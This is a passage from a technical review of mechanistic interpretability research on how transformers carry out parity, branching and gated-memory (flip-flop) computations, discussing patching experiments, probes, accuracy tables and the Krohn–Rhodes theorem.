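If the input is again 0 1 1 0 1, the end-of-input marker is at position 6. After writing the first two flags at positions 7 and 8, the model must write the third. The first attention head locates the marker and copies its position, 6, to the current position, 8. The MLP after it computes 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. The second head uses this result to attend to position 3 and retrieve the third bit. The previous flag is the token at the current position, so neither head has to retrieve it. The last MLP combines the bit with this flag. The two heads do the same job whatever the update rule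 is, and only the last MLP has to implement XOR.

Trained models showed this attention pattern. Their accuracy stayed perfect when Cabannes and colleagues removed all other attention, and fell almost to chance when they removed either of the two links. Another experiment supported the division of labour. After training a model to copy bits, they retrained only its last MLP on parity, and the model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. But some models with small internal representations learned a different solution from the iteration head. They attended only to every other input position, apparently having stored two bits at each. A one-layer model also learned to write correct steps for parity, although the iteration head requires two layers.

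Zhang and colleagues later examined how the model updates its state, using three problems with 60 states each. The simplest, Z₆₀, is addition modulo 60, just as parity is addition modulo 2. A₅ consists of the even permutations of five objects, and A₄ × Z₅ combines the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. The model reads all the inputs and then writes every state in turn.

They patched activations from a prompt with a different next state and found that the most important components were the first MLP, at the position of the current input, and the last few MLPs, at the position where the model writes its answer. Attention heads mattered much less on their measure, which averages the relative rise in the probability of the new state and the relative fall in that of the old one. This measure has no upper limit, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a tenfold increase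 even though the answer stays the same. The ranking of components is therefore more informative than the size of the effects. The low ranking of attention heads is also compatible with the iteration head, because the model may need to fetch from the same position in both prompts, and patching finds only what differs between them.

The next state depends on the current input and the previous state. With 60 possibilities for each, there are 3,600 combinations, and exactly 60 lead to each next state. Parity has only four combinations, two leading to odd and two to even. Zhang and colleagues found that many neurons in the late layers respond to the combinations that lead to one particular state. They could assign 90.0% of neurons in the last MLP to a state, 79.6% in the second-to-last and 38.7% in the third-to-last. They also compared the sets of neurons that pairs of prompts activate. The sets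 should be identical when the prompts lead to the same next state and should not overlap when they lead to different ones. The average score on this comparison was 0.991 out of 1.

They conclude that the model has recovered a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the next state is also the next word the model will write, and neurons close to the output have to make that word more likely in any model that answers correctly. The fall from 90.0% to 38.7% over three layers is more useful, because it shows roughly where the state forms.

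Replacing states the model had written gives stronger evidence. Replacing any state except the most recent one had almost no effect on the next step, but replacing the most recent one cut accuracy to 0.017, about the level of guessing among 60 states. So the model clearly relied on the last state it had written. The low accuracy doesn't show that the model applied the correct rule to the false state, because doing so would always give a wrong answer, as would many kinds of failure. Counting how often the model wrote the state that follows from the false one would show whether it applied the rule.

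This reliance depended on training. After training on traces that contained such errors, the model wrote the correct next state 89.6% of the time despite a false previous one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it learned to use the activations one position further back, which still held the correct state it had been about to write. If so, the model no longer took the state from the visible trace. In another experiment, they trained a model on traces with some steps left out, and a probe could then read the next three states from its activations. A reader could not have inferred either computation from the ordinary-looking steps that the models wrote.

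Sequence length is the biggest difficulty for the automaton claim. An automaton works on inputs of any length, but a transformer trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs was right on 99% of sequences at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries an internal state from one input to the next, stayed at 100%. The transformer may have learned the update rule but failed to fetch the right input at positions it had never seen. If so, the claim holds only for the update rule, and only at the lengths used in training.

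### A state after every bit or only after a change

If fetching is the weak point, a trace that avoids fetching should work better on long strings. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, compared two ways of writing out parity, with E for even and O for odd. The usual format records the state after every bit. The value-change format starts with E and adds a new state only when the parity flips. For 0 1 1 0 1, the two traces are:

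| Format | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A state after every bit | E O E E O | O |
| A state only after a change | E O E O | O |

Small GPT-2-style models with 25 million parameters were trained on strings of up to 30 bits and tested on strings of up to 60. Models using the value-change format kept working at twice the training length, while those using the usual format failed. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, so they indicate what models can learn with each format, but not how reliably they learn it.

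Kraus and colleagues also wrote a program for the value-change trace, in a simple language designed to describe what transformers can learn to do at any length. The program counts the ones in the prompt and the states written so far, and keeps alternating between E and O until there is one more state than there are ones. It never has to identify the next bit, because every trace alternates in the same way, starting from E, and only its length depends on the input.

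A model could produce the value-change trace by counting, without going through the bits in order, even though the trace looks like a record of a running state. The accuracy results are consistent with this counting program but don't prove that the trained models run it. If a model does count, an experimenter looking for the third bit at the third written state might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its trace.

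The value-change format is better but less convenient for patching. Changing one bit makes the trace one state longer or shorter, so everything after the change, including the answer, moves to a different position. In the usual format, the trace stays the same length, so the clean and corrupted traces line up state by state.

### Loops instead of written steps

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly before it answers, so it can go through many steps without writing any of them down. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested whether each loop carries out one step, as it would if a model computing parity processed one bit per loop. They mainly used a task where the model follows arrows from node to node in a graph. The model was trained to take eight steps in eight loops, with feedback only on the final node. On some inputs its intermediate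 predictions moved forward about one node per loop, and on others about two. The same weights advanced the computation by different amounts depending on the state that entered the loop.

Their parity experiment required the answer for n bits after exactly n loops. They trained three models on strings of 1 to 20 bits, then measured when the right answer appeared on longer strings. A procedure that handled one bit per loop would give the answer after n loops at any length. In one model the right answer came earlier than that, and in the other two it came later, with the gap growing by between 0.6 and 1.3 loops for every hundred bits. The drift is slight, but it matters because parity depends on every bit.

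Wu and colleagues tried to correct the models by keeping their weights fixed and training a small linear adjustment to the state between loops. They trained it on strings of 20 to 40 bits. In one model, the adjustment raised average accuracy on strings of 101 to 500 bits from 45.05% to 73.73% and cut the drift to about a fifth of its original size, but it lowered accuracy on strings of 505 to 1,000 bits from 47.55% to 36.40%. In another model, the drift got worse while accuracy rose by about one percentage point, so timing can't be the full explanation. The description "one loop, one update of the flag" fits the design of the task better than the behavior of the trained models.

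### Parity as coin flips

Unlike the parity problems so far, the one in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) is written in sentences, as a short story about a coin. The first bit sets the starting side, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. Each later bit becomes a sentence in which Alice or Bob either flips the coin (1) or doesn't (0). For 0 1 1 0 1, the coin starts on tails, then Alice flips, Bob flips, Alice doesn't flip and Bob flips. The coin shows tails, heads, tails, tails and heads, which match the values of the flag in the first table.

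Amos and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on stories with up to 10, 20 or 40 operations and tested it on up to 100. They compared answering directly, writing a chain of thought, and their own method, Thinking States. In that method the model produces a short thought, such as "heads", while it is still reading, and the system adds a compressed version of the thought to the tokens that follow. All three versions reached 100% at the lengths used in training. On longer stories they scored as follows:

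| Method | Trained on up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.67% | 57.50% | 59.60% |
| Chain of thought | 12.35% | 38.12% | 64.38% |
| Thinking States | 98.37% | 99.02% | 100.00% |

The direct answers were only slightly better than chance. The chain of thought did far worse than chance after training on short stories, probably because the model often failed to finish with a usable answer. Thinking States avoids the fetching problem because it produces each thought right next to the sentence that thought depends on. Its success confirms that a language model can carry the flag forward when the system has a built-in channel for it, but it is little evidence of what an ordinary model does when it reads the same story.

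Even this mild change of wording makes patching harder. The sentence in which Alice doesn't flip the coin is longer than the one in which she does, so changing one bit shifts every later token. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they rewrote their permutations as instructions, because a swap took five tokens and a rotation took seven. They patched by token position anyway and treated the result as an approximation. The patterns still looked associative, but the signs of an early parity computation now appeared in the Pythia model with ordinary language training and not in the one without it, the reverse of the tendency they had seen with symbols. They compared one model of each kind, so this is only a hint that wording can affect the mechanism.

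In other respects the coin story is still a bit string. Each sentence after the first describes one operation, the operations appear in order, and the people take turns. Nobody drops the coin or looks at it halfway through. A few lines of code could recover the bits by checking each sentence for the word "doesn't". The stories use everyday English, but solving them doesn't require a model to work out from the text what the operations are.

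## Branching and the choice between two computations

In a branching problem, a condition c decides which of two values is the answer:

y = a if c = 1, otherwise y = b.

A gate is a branch in which one of the two values is whatever the memory already holds.

Suppose c = 1, a = 7 and b = 4, so the answer is 7. A generator can make three counterfactuals from this item by flipping the condition c to 0, changing the chosen value a to 9, or changing the unchosen value b to 8. The correct answers are then 4, 9 and 7. The table compares the correct rule with three faulty ones, each of which fails on exactly one counterfactual.

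| Rule the model follows | Original | c becomes 0 | a becomes 9 | b becomes 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Always a | 7 | 7 (wrong) | 9 | 7 |
| 7 if c = 1, otherwise 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 (wrong) | 7 |
| The larger value if c = 1, otherwise the smaller | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 (wrong) |

A model that always gives *a* does not read the condition. One that has learned to answer 7 or 4 reads the condition but copies nothing from the prompt. One that picks a value by its size rather than its slot reads the condition and copies the value, but its routing is wrong.

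The same prompts can supply activations for patching. If an experimenter copies an activation from one of them into the original run, the new answer depends on what that activation holds:

| What the activation holds | From the run with c = 0 | With a = 9 | With b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Which slot to copy from | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| The value of a | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| The value of b | 7 | 7 | 7 |
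| The selected value | 4 | 9 | 7 |

No patch reveals the value of b, because the original run does not use it. To test for b, the experimenter has to start from a prompt with c = 0, where replacing the 4 with an 8 should change the answer to 8. The rows for the condition and the slot are also identical, so these three counterfactuals don't distinguish a state that holds "c is 1" from one that holds "copy a". The experimenter can separate them by reversing the rule to "b if c = 1, otherwise a" and leaving c at 1. This keeps the condition the same but changes the slot, so patching a state that holds the condition should leave the answer at 7, and patching one that holds the slot should change it to 4.

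### Separating the condition from the answer

Thavarasa and Sukumar used a reversed rule in this way. The run that received their patches had their usual rule ("dog" for numbers above 5, otherwise "cat") and a high number, so its answer was "dog". They copied the state at the last token, one layer at a time, from three other prompts:

| Source of the patch | Its condition | Its answer | Result if the state holds the condition | Result if it holds the answer |
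|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, low number | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, high number | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, low number | false | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, the effect of patches at layers 20 to 22 depended on the condition. Patches from runs with the reversed rule and a high number changed no answers. Patches from runs with the reversed rule and a low number changed 97% to 100% of them, even though the source run and the patched run both had the answer "dog" before the patch. At layer 23, the high-number patches changed 99% of answers and the low-number patches changed none. Patches at the number's position had their largest effect around layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. The model therefore seems to test the condition at the number, move the result to the last token and only then turn it into a word.

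Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this with three models and six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met a criterion fixed in advance. The other, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer their selection rule picked but met it at an earlier one. In these prompts the condition is true exactly when the number is high, so the state might hold "high number" rather than "condition true". Patching between prompts that test whether 6 is greater than 5 and whether 6 is greater than 7 would distinguish the two readings, because the number stays the same while the truth of the condition changes. They did not run this test, but they found similar layers for conditions about set membership and vowels, where the size of a number doesn't matter.

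Routing was harder to isolate. Researchers trained a method to find a small part of the activation that would swap the answers "dog" and "cat" when exchanged between runs, and it worked on every held-out item. Exchanging the same part on prompts with "fox" and "owl" changed at most 1.3% of answers. In Gemma-3-4B, the exchange still worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were "dog" and "cat". The part evidently encoded a preference between those two words rather than a general instruction to take the other branch. Without the test on a second pair of words, the perfect score would have looked like evidence of a general router. Such a router could still exist in a part of the model, or in a form, that the search didn't cover.

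### Computing both branches and selecting late

"Dog" and "cat" are already in the prompt, so the model only has to choose between them, but the branches of a program usually contain computations. Suppose the rule is "a + 2 if c = 1, otherwise b × 3", again with a = 7 and b = 4. When c = 1, a model could read the condition first and compute only 9, or it could compute both 9 and 12 and discard the 12 at the end. Both strategies give the right answer to every counterfactual, so testing the answers alone can't distinguish them.

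The order of the prompt limits what the model can do. If a and b come before the condition c, the activations at their positions can't depend on c, so the model has to keep both values, or both results, available until it reaches c. If c comes first, the model can mark the relevant value as it reads. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a difference of this kind when Llama-70B had to pick an item, such as the fruit, from a list. When the question followed the list, a small set of attention heads encoded what to look for and searched the list at the end. Copying this encoding from a prompt about fruit into a prompt about vehicles made the model choose the fruit in the new list about 86% of the time. When the question came first, the same transfer worked poorly, and the model relied more on flags attached to matching items as it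 read them. An experiment that mixed the two orders would average over two mechanisms.

One way to test for the compute-both strategy is to train a probe to find the result of the unchosen branch. Success is weaker evidence if the probe only has to say which of two candidates the model did not choose, because it can identify the chosen one and find the other by elimination. Sion (2026) ran into this problem in *Before the Choice*, which uses small symbolic worlds where a model chooses among paths. In a redesigned test, the model made the same choice in two matched worlds that differed in which of two other options, B or C, led onwards. The representations of B and C that the decoder could compare were identical in both worlds, so elimination could not help. The decoder's accuracy was 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.18). The decoder had passed its positive controls, but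 Sion does not treat the result as proof that the model represents only the chosen path.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that models keep alternatives available. It reports that, on easier problems, hidden states retain information about correct continuations that the model does not use. In a branching problem, however, the condition makes one of the two results wrong, and a model may be less likely to compute a result it can already rule out.

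Patching could show whether the model computes the unchosen result for the rule above. The test uses a second prompt, also with c = 1, whose unchosen branch is b + 6 with b = 5. One patch copies the state suspected of holding the unchosen result from this prompt into the original run, and another patch at a later layer flips the condition. If the state holds a finished result, the answer should be 11. If it holds only the value of b, the model still has to apply the original prompt's rule, and the answer should be 15. An answer of 12 would mean that the copied state did not affect the answer.

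### Propositional logic and Boolean trees

Some of the earliest detailed work on this kind of selection in a pretrained model used propositional logic. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *A Implies B*, studied Mistral-7B and small transformers trained only on the task. In a typical problem, the model is given the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", along with the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true, and must find the truth value of either C or E. It has to begin its answer with the relevant fact, which is A if the question is about C and D if it is about E. The letter in the question works as the condition because it determines which rule and facts matter, so changing it is equivalent to flipping c.

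Patching between such pairs pointed to four groups of attention heads in Mistral-7B. The clearest examples sat at successive depths:

- A head in layer 12 attended to the conclusion of the rule that the question was about.
- A head in layer 13 moved this information to the last position.
- Heads in layer 16 attended to the facts.
- A head in layer 19 attended to the letter that the model should give as its answer.

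In the small transformers, a routing signal changed how the model processed the problem depending on the type of rule the question concerned.

The 2025 version of the paper extended the analysis to Gemma-2 9B and 27B and found the same four groups of heads in both. The 27B model also had heads that processed the logical operator. On the "or" problems, Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma-2 9B about 83%. Three-layer models trained on the task were almost perfect, but their steps were much harder to separate. A model can therefore be accurate without a clean division into stages, and a pretrained model may not use the mechanism found in a small model trained on the task.

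Hong and colleagues also describe the pretrained models as lazy: most of the circuit becomes active only after the question appears. Under the compute-both strategy, a model could instead work out C and E while reading the facts, then look up the one it needs. Changing the question can't test for this early computation, because the activations before the question are identical in both runs. Better evidence that the models wait is that some heads attend to the facts again after the question, which a model with both results ready would not need to do. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Yan and colleagues found a similar return to the facts in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, using 11 logical rules. The fact tokens still affected the answer in the middle layers, and on harder problems in the late layers too.

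Boolean expressions are also branches, since "A and B" equals B if A is true and False otherwise. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) used expressions with 31 operations arranged in a tree of depth 5. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning gave the right final answer to 59% of them when it had to answer immediately, and to 99.2% when it wrote out the steps. In 98% of the written traces, every intermediate value was correct.

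They then followed individual intermediate values through the trace. At each point they divided the activations into two groups, according to whether a given operation came out true or false, and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the groups. Their measure is

capacity = 2 / N,

where N is the number of random dimensions needed for the separation, so a higher capacity means that the groups are easier to tell apart. Capacity for an operation rose just before the model wrote its result, fell back almost to the baseline, and rose again when a later operation needed that result. Trained probes, by contrast, could still read the value with over 90% accuracy while the model was working on the next two operations. A probe can evidently find a value long after the model has stopped preparing it for use.

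To check whether the second rise only meant that the model was about to write the earlier value again, the researchers had it write asterisks in place of the values. The rise still occurred. The pattern also appeared when the facts came from a paragraph about an applicant and the model had to compare attributes such as age and income with thresholds. The timing is consistent with the model using each value when it is needed, but the researchers did not replace a value to see whether the next result changed. The prompt also told the model to solve every operation in order, so it had to work out X in "False and X" even though X doesn't affect the result. We therefore can't tell from these traces whether the model would skip a branch it doesn't need.

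### Executing a branch and predicting a keyword

Suppose a Python loop goes through the list 3, 8, 5 and adds each number to a total, with the lines "if n > 6:" and "break" before the addition. Executing the program gives a total of 3, because the loop stops at 8. If the 8 becomes a 4, the loop runs to the end and the total is 12. A model completing the code after "if n > 6:" has to predict the next word, not compute the total. The most likely word may be "break" with either list, since a programmer can write it whether or not the condition will ever be true.

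*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* concerns this second skill. The study chose five attention heads by ranking heads on how much their output directly raised or lowered the scores of the keywords "break" and "continue". Patching these five recovered 25.4% of the gap for "break", but the recovery for "continue" was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The measure for "continue" moved a little, mainly because the score of the competing word "break" changed. So the five heads are not a general switch between the two keywords. Neither result is evidence about how a model executes a loop, because no experiment required the model to work out whether the condition was true.

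Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested execution by generating 24,300 short Python programs in six families, one of them made up of conditionals, and asking for the single-digit result. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they compared the first layer where a probe could read the correct answer from the model's internal state with the first layer where the model could also produce the answer from that state. To find the second layer, they copied the state into a prompt that contained the question but no code and let the remaining layers run. Among programs for which both layers were found, the second came an average of 10.7 layers after the first, more than a third of the model's depth.

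For branching, this delay has two possible explanations. The state may hold the answer in a form that the model can't use yet. Or it may hold "the condition is true, copy a", which the model could have acted on if the code had still been there. Removing the code makes these two cases look the same. Chen, Guo and colleagues also put early states back into the last few layers of runs that had never reached the second point. This corrected 22% to 38% of those runs, depending on the family, so at least some of the early states contained a usable answer.

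Code can also offer a model two answers without any explicit condition to choose between them. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 triplets of short Python functions. In one version the function's name or comment agreed with the code. In another they changed the name or comment, for example from "even" to "odd", and in the third they changed the code instead. Every change took the same number of tokens in all four models. The models had to predict the output, and they were right this often:

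| Model | Name and code agree | Name or comment changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Many of the wrong answers were the ones the name or comment suggested. The size of the drop partly reflects the choice of examples, which include only pairs where the conflict misled at least one of the four models.

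Patching was most effective at the changed words around layer 2 (median recovery 1.01), at a few tokens between the changed words and the last token around layers 10 and 11 (0.52), and at the last token around layers 23 to 26 (1.00). The high recovery at the changed words and the last token would be expected in almost any task, because replacing a changed word's state in an early layer is nearly the same as replacing the word, and replacing the last token's state in a late layer is nearly the same as replacing the answer. The tokens in between are more informative. For example, in one function that checks whether a number is even, the 0 in the comparison carried part of the effect. These tokens were counted only if their recovery was at least 0.3, which raises their median.

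The results show where the conflict affects the answer, but they don't identify a component that selects between name and code, or show how a model executes an if-statement. Studying how a model executes an if-statement would require a pair that keeps the names and comments fixed and changes only the value that the condition tests. Abdelsalam and colleagues list control-flow conditions as a possible subject for the same method.

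## Gating and the control of memory

In a gating problem, a control signal g decides at each step whether the input x replaces the stored value s:

sₜ = gₜxₜ + (1 − gₜ)sₜ₋₁, where gₜ is 0 or 1.

If gₜ = 1, the second term is zero and the memory takes the new input. If gₜ = 0, the first term is zero and the memory stays as it was. This update is the branching rule with gₜ as the condition. A gated memory depends on only one input bit, determined by the control signals, whereas a parity flag depends on every bit so far.

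In the flip-flop string "w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r", each instruction comes before its bit. The stored value after each step is:

| Instruction and bit | w 0 | i 1 | w 1 | i 0 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Stored value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | answer: 1 |

Changing one token gives a counterfactual that is still aligned with the original:

| Change | New string | Answer |
|---|---|---|
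| Last ignored bit | w 0 i 1 w 1 i **1** r | 1 |
| Last written bit | w 0 i 1 w **0** i 0 r | 0 |
| Last "i" becomes "w" | w 0 i 1 w 1 **w** 0 r | 0 |
| Second "w" becomes "i" | w 0 i 1 **i** 1 i 0 r | 0 |
| First written bit | w **1** i 1 w 1 i 0 r | 1 |

A model that always copied the second-to-last bit would get the original string and the first two changes right. It would fail on the third, which changes the instruction but not the bits. A dataset that varied only the bits could miss this error.

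A model that passes all these tests could either carry the 1 forward through the positions of "i 0" or leave it where it was written and fetch it on reaching "r". To tell these apart, an experimenter could take the run in which the last written bit is 0 and copy its states at "i 0" into the original run, one layer at a time. The answer should change to 0 at some layer if the model carries the bit forward, and stay at 1 if the model fetches it from where it was written.

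### A gate in the task and a gate in the model

Engineers also use "gate" for a part of a network. An LSTM has gates that multiply the contents of its memory by numbers between 0 and 1, and newer recurrent models such as Mamba-2 have similar ones. Training determines what these gates respond to, so they need not open at "w" and close at "i".

A model with built-in gates can fail a gating task that a model without them mostly solves. *PRISM* (2026), which introduces a recurrent model of the same name, includes two control tasks. In Silence Gate, the prompt contains a trigger and some pairs, such as a = 5 and b = 9, and then asks for a. The answer is 5 if the trigger is ON and a null symbol if it is OFF. In MUX, a selector picks one of two channels, so this is an ordinary branching problem. Very small models had these accuracies:

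| Model | Built-in gates | Silence Gate | MUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Linear attention | no | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Mixture of memories | yes | 0.50 | 0.97 |

All four models scored 0.98 on a task that only required recalling pairs, so poor recall alone can't explain the low scores. A model that ignored the trigger would score about 0.5 if ON and OFF were equally common. Silence Gate differs from the update rule above because OFF suppresses the answer instead of preserving an older value.

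The generator draws data, control and noise tokens from separate vocabularies, which *PRISM* presents as a guard against memorising particular tokens. This also makes patching easier, since an experimenter can swap ON and OFF without changing the data. But it simplifies part of the task, because a model can recognise noise from the token itself. In a flip-flop string, the same 0 can be data or noise, depending only on the instruction before it. The experiments measured accuracy and did not patch the models, so they compare architectures without identifying how any of them implements gating.

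### Flip-flop strings and their sporadic errors

Liu and colleagues introduced flip-flop language modelling in 2023. Their strings are 512 tokens long, start with a write and end with a read. In the training strings, a tenth of the other instructions are writes and a tenth are reads. Liu and colleagues scored only the bits that follow a read, because the others are random. Their main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters.

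The transformers could appear perfect on new strings with the same mixture as the training data, but they made occasional errors on both the sparse strings (98% ignores) and the dense strings (10% ignores). Liu and colleagues called these errors attention glitches. Error rates varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and between points within a single run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many examples reached 100% accuracy in all 100 runs.

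Any accuracy below 100% counted as a failure because a longer computation may use its memory many times. If one read in a thousand goes wrong, a computation with a thousand independent reads has a 63% chance of at least one error.

The transformers did not lack capacity, since two layers are enough to represent a solution. One possible cause is dilution. Suppose a head gives the correct position a score that is higher by c than the scores of n other positions. The correct position then receives this share of the attention:

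weight = eᶜ / (eᶜ + n).

With c = 5, the share is 0.86 among 25 other positions but only 0.37 among 250. Dilution could explain errors over long distances, but writes and reads are close together in dense strings. The harder part there may be choosing between several writes, and a head can attend sharply to the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy. Larger models and longer training helped a little. Randomly blanking out parts of the input representations during training (dropout) substantially reduced errors on sparse strings, as did penalizing widely spread attention. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked much better, and 6 of 25 such runs made no detected errors, but these models had already seen the kinds of strings that made the test difficult.

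The attention penalties made the models easier to interpret but not reliable. In one such model, a head attended to the most recent write, exactly as in an ideal solution. Another concentrated its attention on an early write and gave the wrong answer. A clean attention pattern on a few strings is therefore weak evidence that a model always retrieves the right bit.

They also found that pretrained language models with around 10 billion parameters could process flip-flops worded as ordinary text after seeing examples in the prompt. These models also made rare errors, more often on longer sequences.

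### Finding the most recent write

*Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty. In idealised transformers with limited numerical precision and no information about position, ordinary attention is equivalent to attention that picks the earliest of several equally good matches, so no such model can find the most recent write in strings of every length. Real models usually receive position information, but they have to learn to combine it with the instructions.

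Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, tested nine ways of handling position in four-layer transformers. Their own method, threshold relative attention (TRA), first removes irrelevant positions completely and then measures distance only among those that remain. For flip-flops, this would mean discarding the ignored bits and taking the nearest write. All nine methods were perfect on the training mixture, but four of them had these scores on the harder strings:

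| Position method | Dense strings fully correct | Sparse strings fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Rotary, the usual method | 100% | 72.82% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100% | 93.40% |
| TRA | 100% | 100% |

The model without position information fails on dense strings, which fits the theory because those strings contain many writes to choose between. Its success on sparse strings is also compatible with the theory, because the theorem doesn't rule out a solution that works at 512 tokens. The two columns are hard to compare because a dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse one has three or four. If a string counts as correct only when every read is correct, a model that gets about 94% of individual reads right could score 0.15% on dense strings.

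The Forgetting Transformer has a gate built into its attention. A head normally weights an earlier position by comparing its key, a vector computed at that position, with a query vector computed at the current one. *PaTH Attention* (2025) gives the gated version as

weight of position j at position i ∝ exp(kⱼ · qᵢ) × fⱼ₊₁ × … × fᵢ,

where k is the key, q is the query and each f is a learned number between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 at a write would suppress everything before it, which is exactly what the flip-flop task needs. The gate improved sparse accuracy in the four-layer models, but in the one-layer models of *PaTH Attention* it barely helped. The error rate on sparse strings was 36.3% with the gate and 40.3% with ordinary rotary attention.

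*PaTH Attention* proposes a method that transforms the comparison between two tokens according to the tokens between them, and this method cut the figure to 0.0001%. Part of the gap may come from a simpler advantage, which is that the method computes its transformations from windows of three tokens and so has a way to connect a bit with its instruction. In one layer of ordinary attention, a 0 after "w" and a 0 after "i" have the same content, so the head can't distinguish data from noise using the bit alone.

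### When a write can be undone

A write in a flip-flop string makes all earlier writes irrelevant, so a model can discard everything before it. Other tasks require discarding only the latest item. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of typing "cat", pressing backspace and typing "r". A forget gate strong enough to remove the "t" also suppresses the "c" and the "a". Liu's alternative lets a later token remove the newest items while older ones keep their weight. On sequences that add and remove items, one-layer heads of this kind succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, while heads with forget gates succeeded in none. The heads were trained directly on which positions to attend to, so we don't yet know whether they would learn the same behaviour from correct answers alone.

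Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, added an undo instruction to the flip-flop task. It cancels the latest remaining write and restores the value before it, so the answer after "w 1 w 0 undo" is 1. Zhou trained small Mamba-2 models on strings of up to 50 tokens. On the standard task, the two-layer model scored 100% at these lengths and 99.05% on strings of 51 to 100 tokens. With undo, it scored 98.55% and 87.35%.

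Zhou's explanation is that the model inverts the current bit instead of recovering the earlier one. That shortcut works for "w 1 w 0 undo" but fails for "w 1 w 1 undo", where the answer should still be 1. In a harder test with eleven writes followed by ten undos, accuracy fell to 41.10%. Zhou then altered bits that an undo had already discarded, which should not affect the answer. Of the 552 sequences the model had got right, 38.04% were sensitive to this change.

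This is good evidence that the model often fails to restore its memory properly, but inversion can't fully explain the low score. Ten inversions cancel out, so a model that inverted at every undo would answer with the last written bit. If the bits were random, this would match the correct answer, the first written bit, half the time. A score below 50% suggests that some other error also contributes.

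### Input gates and output gates in a working-memory task

Psychologists distinguish between an input gate, which controls what enters working memory, and an output gate, which controls what a person retrieves from it. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* tests both with a task that has two memory registers. At each step, the model reads an instruction, a register number and a symbol. It must judge whether the symbol is the same as the one in that register, and the instruction determines whether the new symbol then replaces the old one. Suppose register 0 starts with A and register 1 with B:

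| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Answer | Registers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | C | different | C, B |
| Ignore | 1 | C | different | C, B |
| Ignore | 0 | C | same | C, B |

Changing "Store" to "Ignore" leaves A in register 0, so the last answer becomes "different".

The researchers trained transformers with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLPs, and examined one that got every test answer right. Its first layer mostly gathered each step's instruction, register and symbol at the symbol's position. In its second layer, 86.8% of the attention went to steps marked "Store" and 0.4% to steps marked "Ignore".

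In patching experiments, the researchers changed "Store" to "Ignore" and copied over only the second-layer keys for that step. Attention moved away from the step every time. When they changed the register in the current question and copied over only the query, attention moved to the symbol last stored in the other register. They therefore describe the keys as input gates and the queries as output gates.

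The update rule overwrites the old value, but this mechanism doesn't. This kind of transformer can't revise an earlier step's key when it reads a later step, so an outdated symbol keeps its "Store" key. The model must also find the most recent match, which is the same step that causes trouble in flip-flop strings. The study didn't test longer sequences or additional registers.

The researchers then trained 20 more models. Five got everything right, and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models passed both patching tests completely before the middle of training, while some of the others scored as low as 49% on these tests. High accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee this mechanism. A model that fails a patching test could still have a gate. The first model kept a second copy of each step's information at the answer's position, and a patch to the symbol's key might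 not affect a model that relied on such a copy.

### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem

One reason to study flip-flops and parity together is that both are elementary components in a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes. They proved in 1965 that a chain of such components can reproduce the behaviour of any finite automaton. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (2020) describes the chain as feed-forward, meaning that each component receives only the input and the states of the components before it. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) lists the components as the flip-flop and all the simple groups. A simple group here is a finite system of reversible rearrangements that doesn't break down into smaller ones. Parity is the smallest, and its two elements are "swap" and "leave alone".

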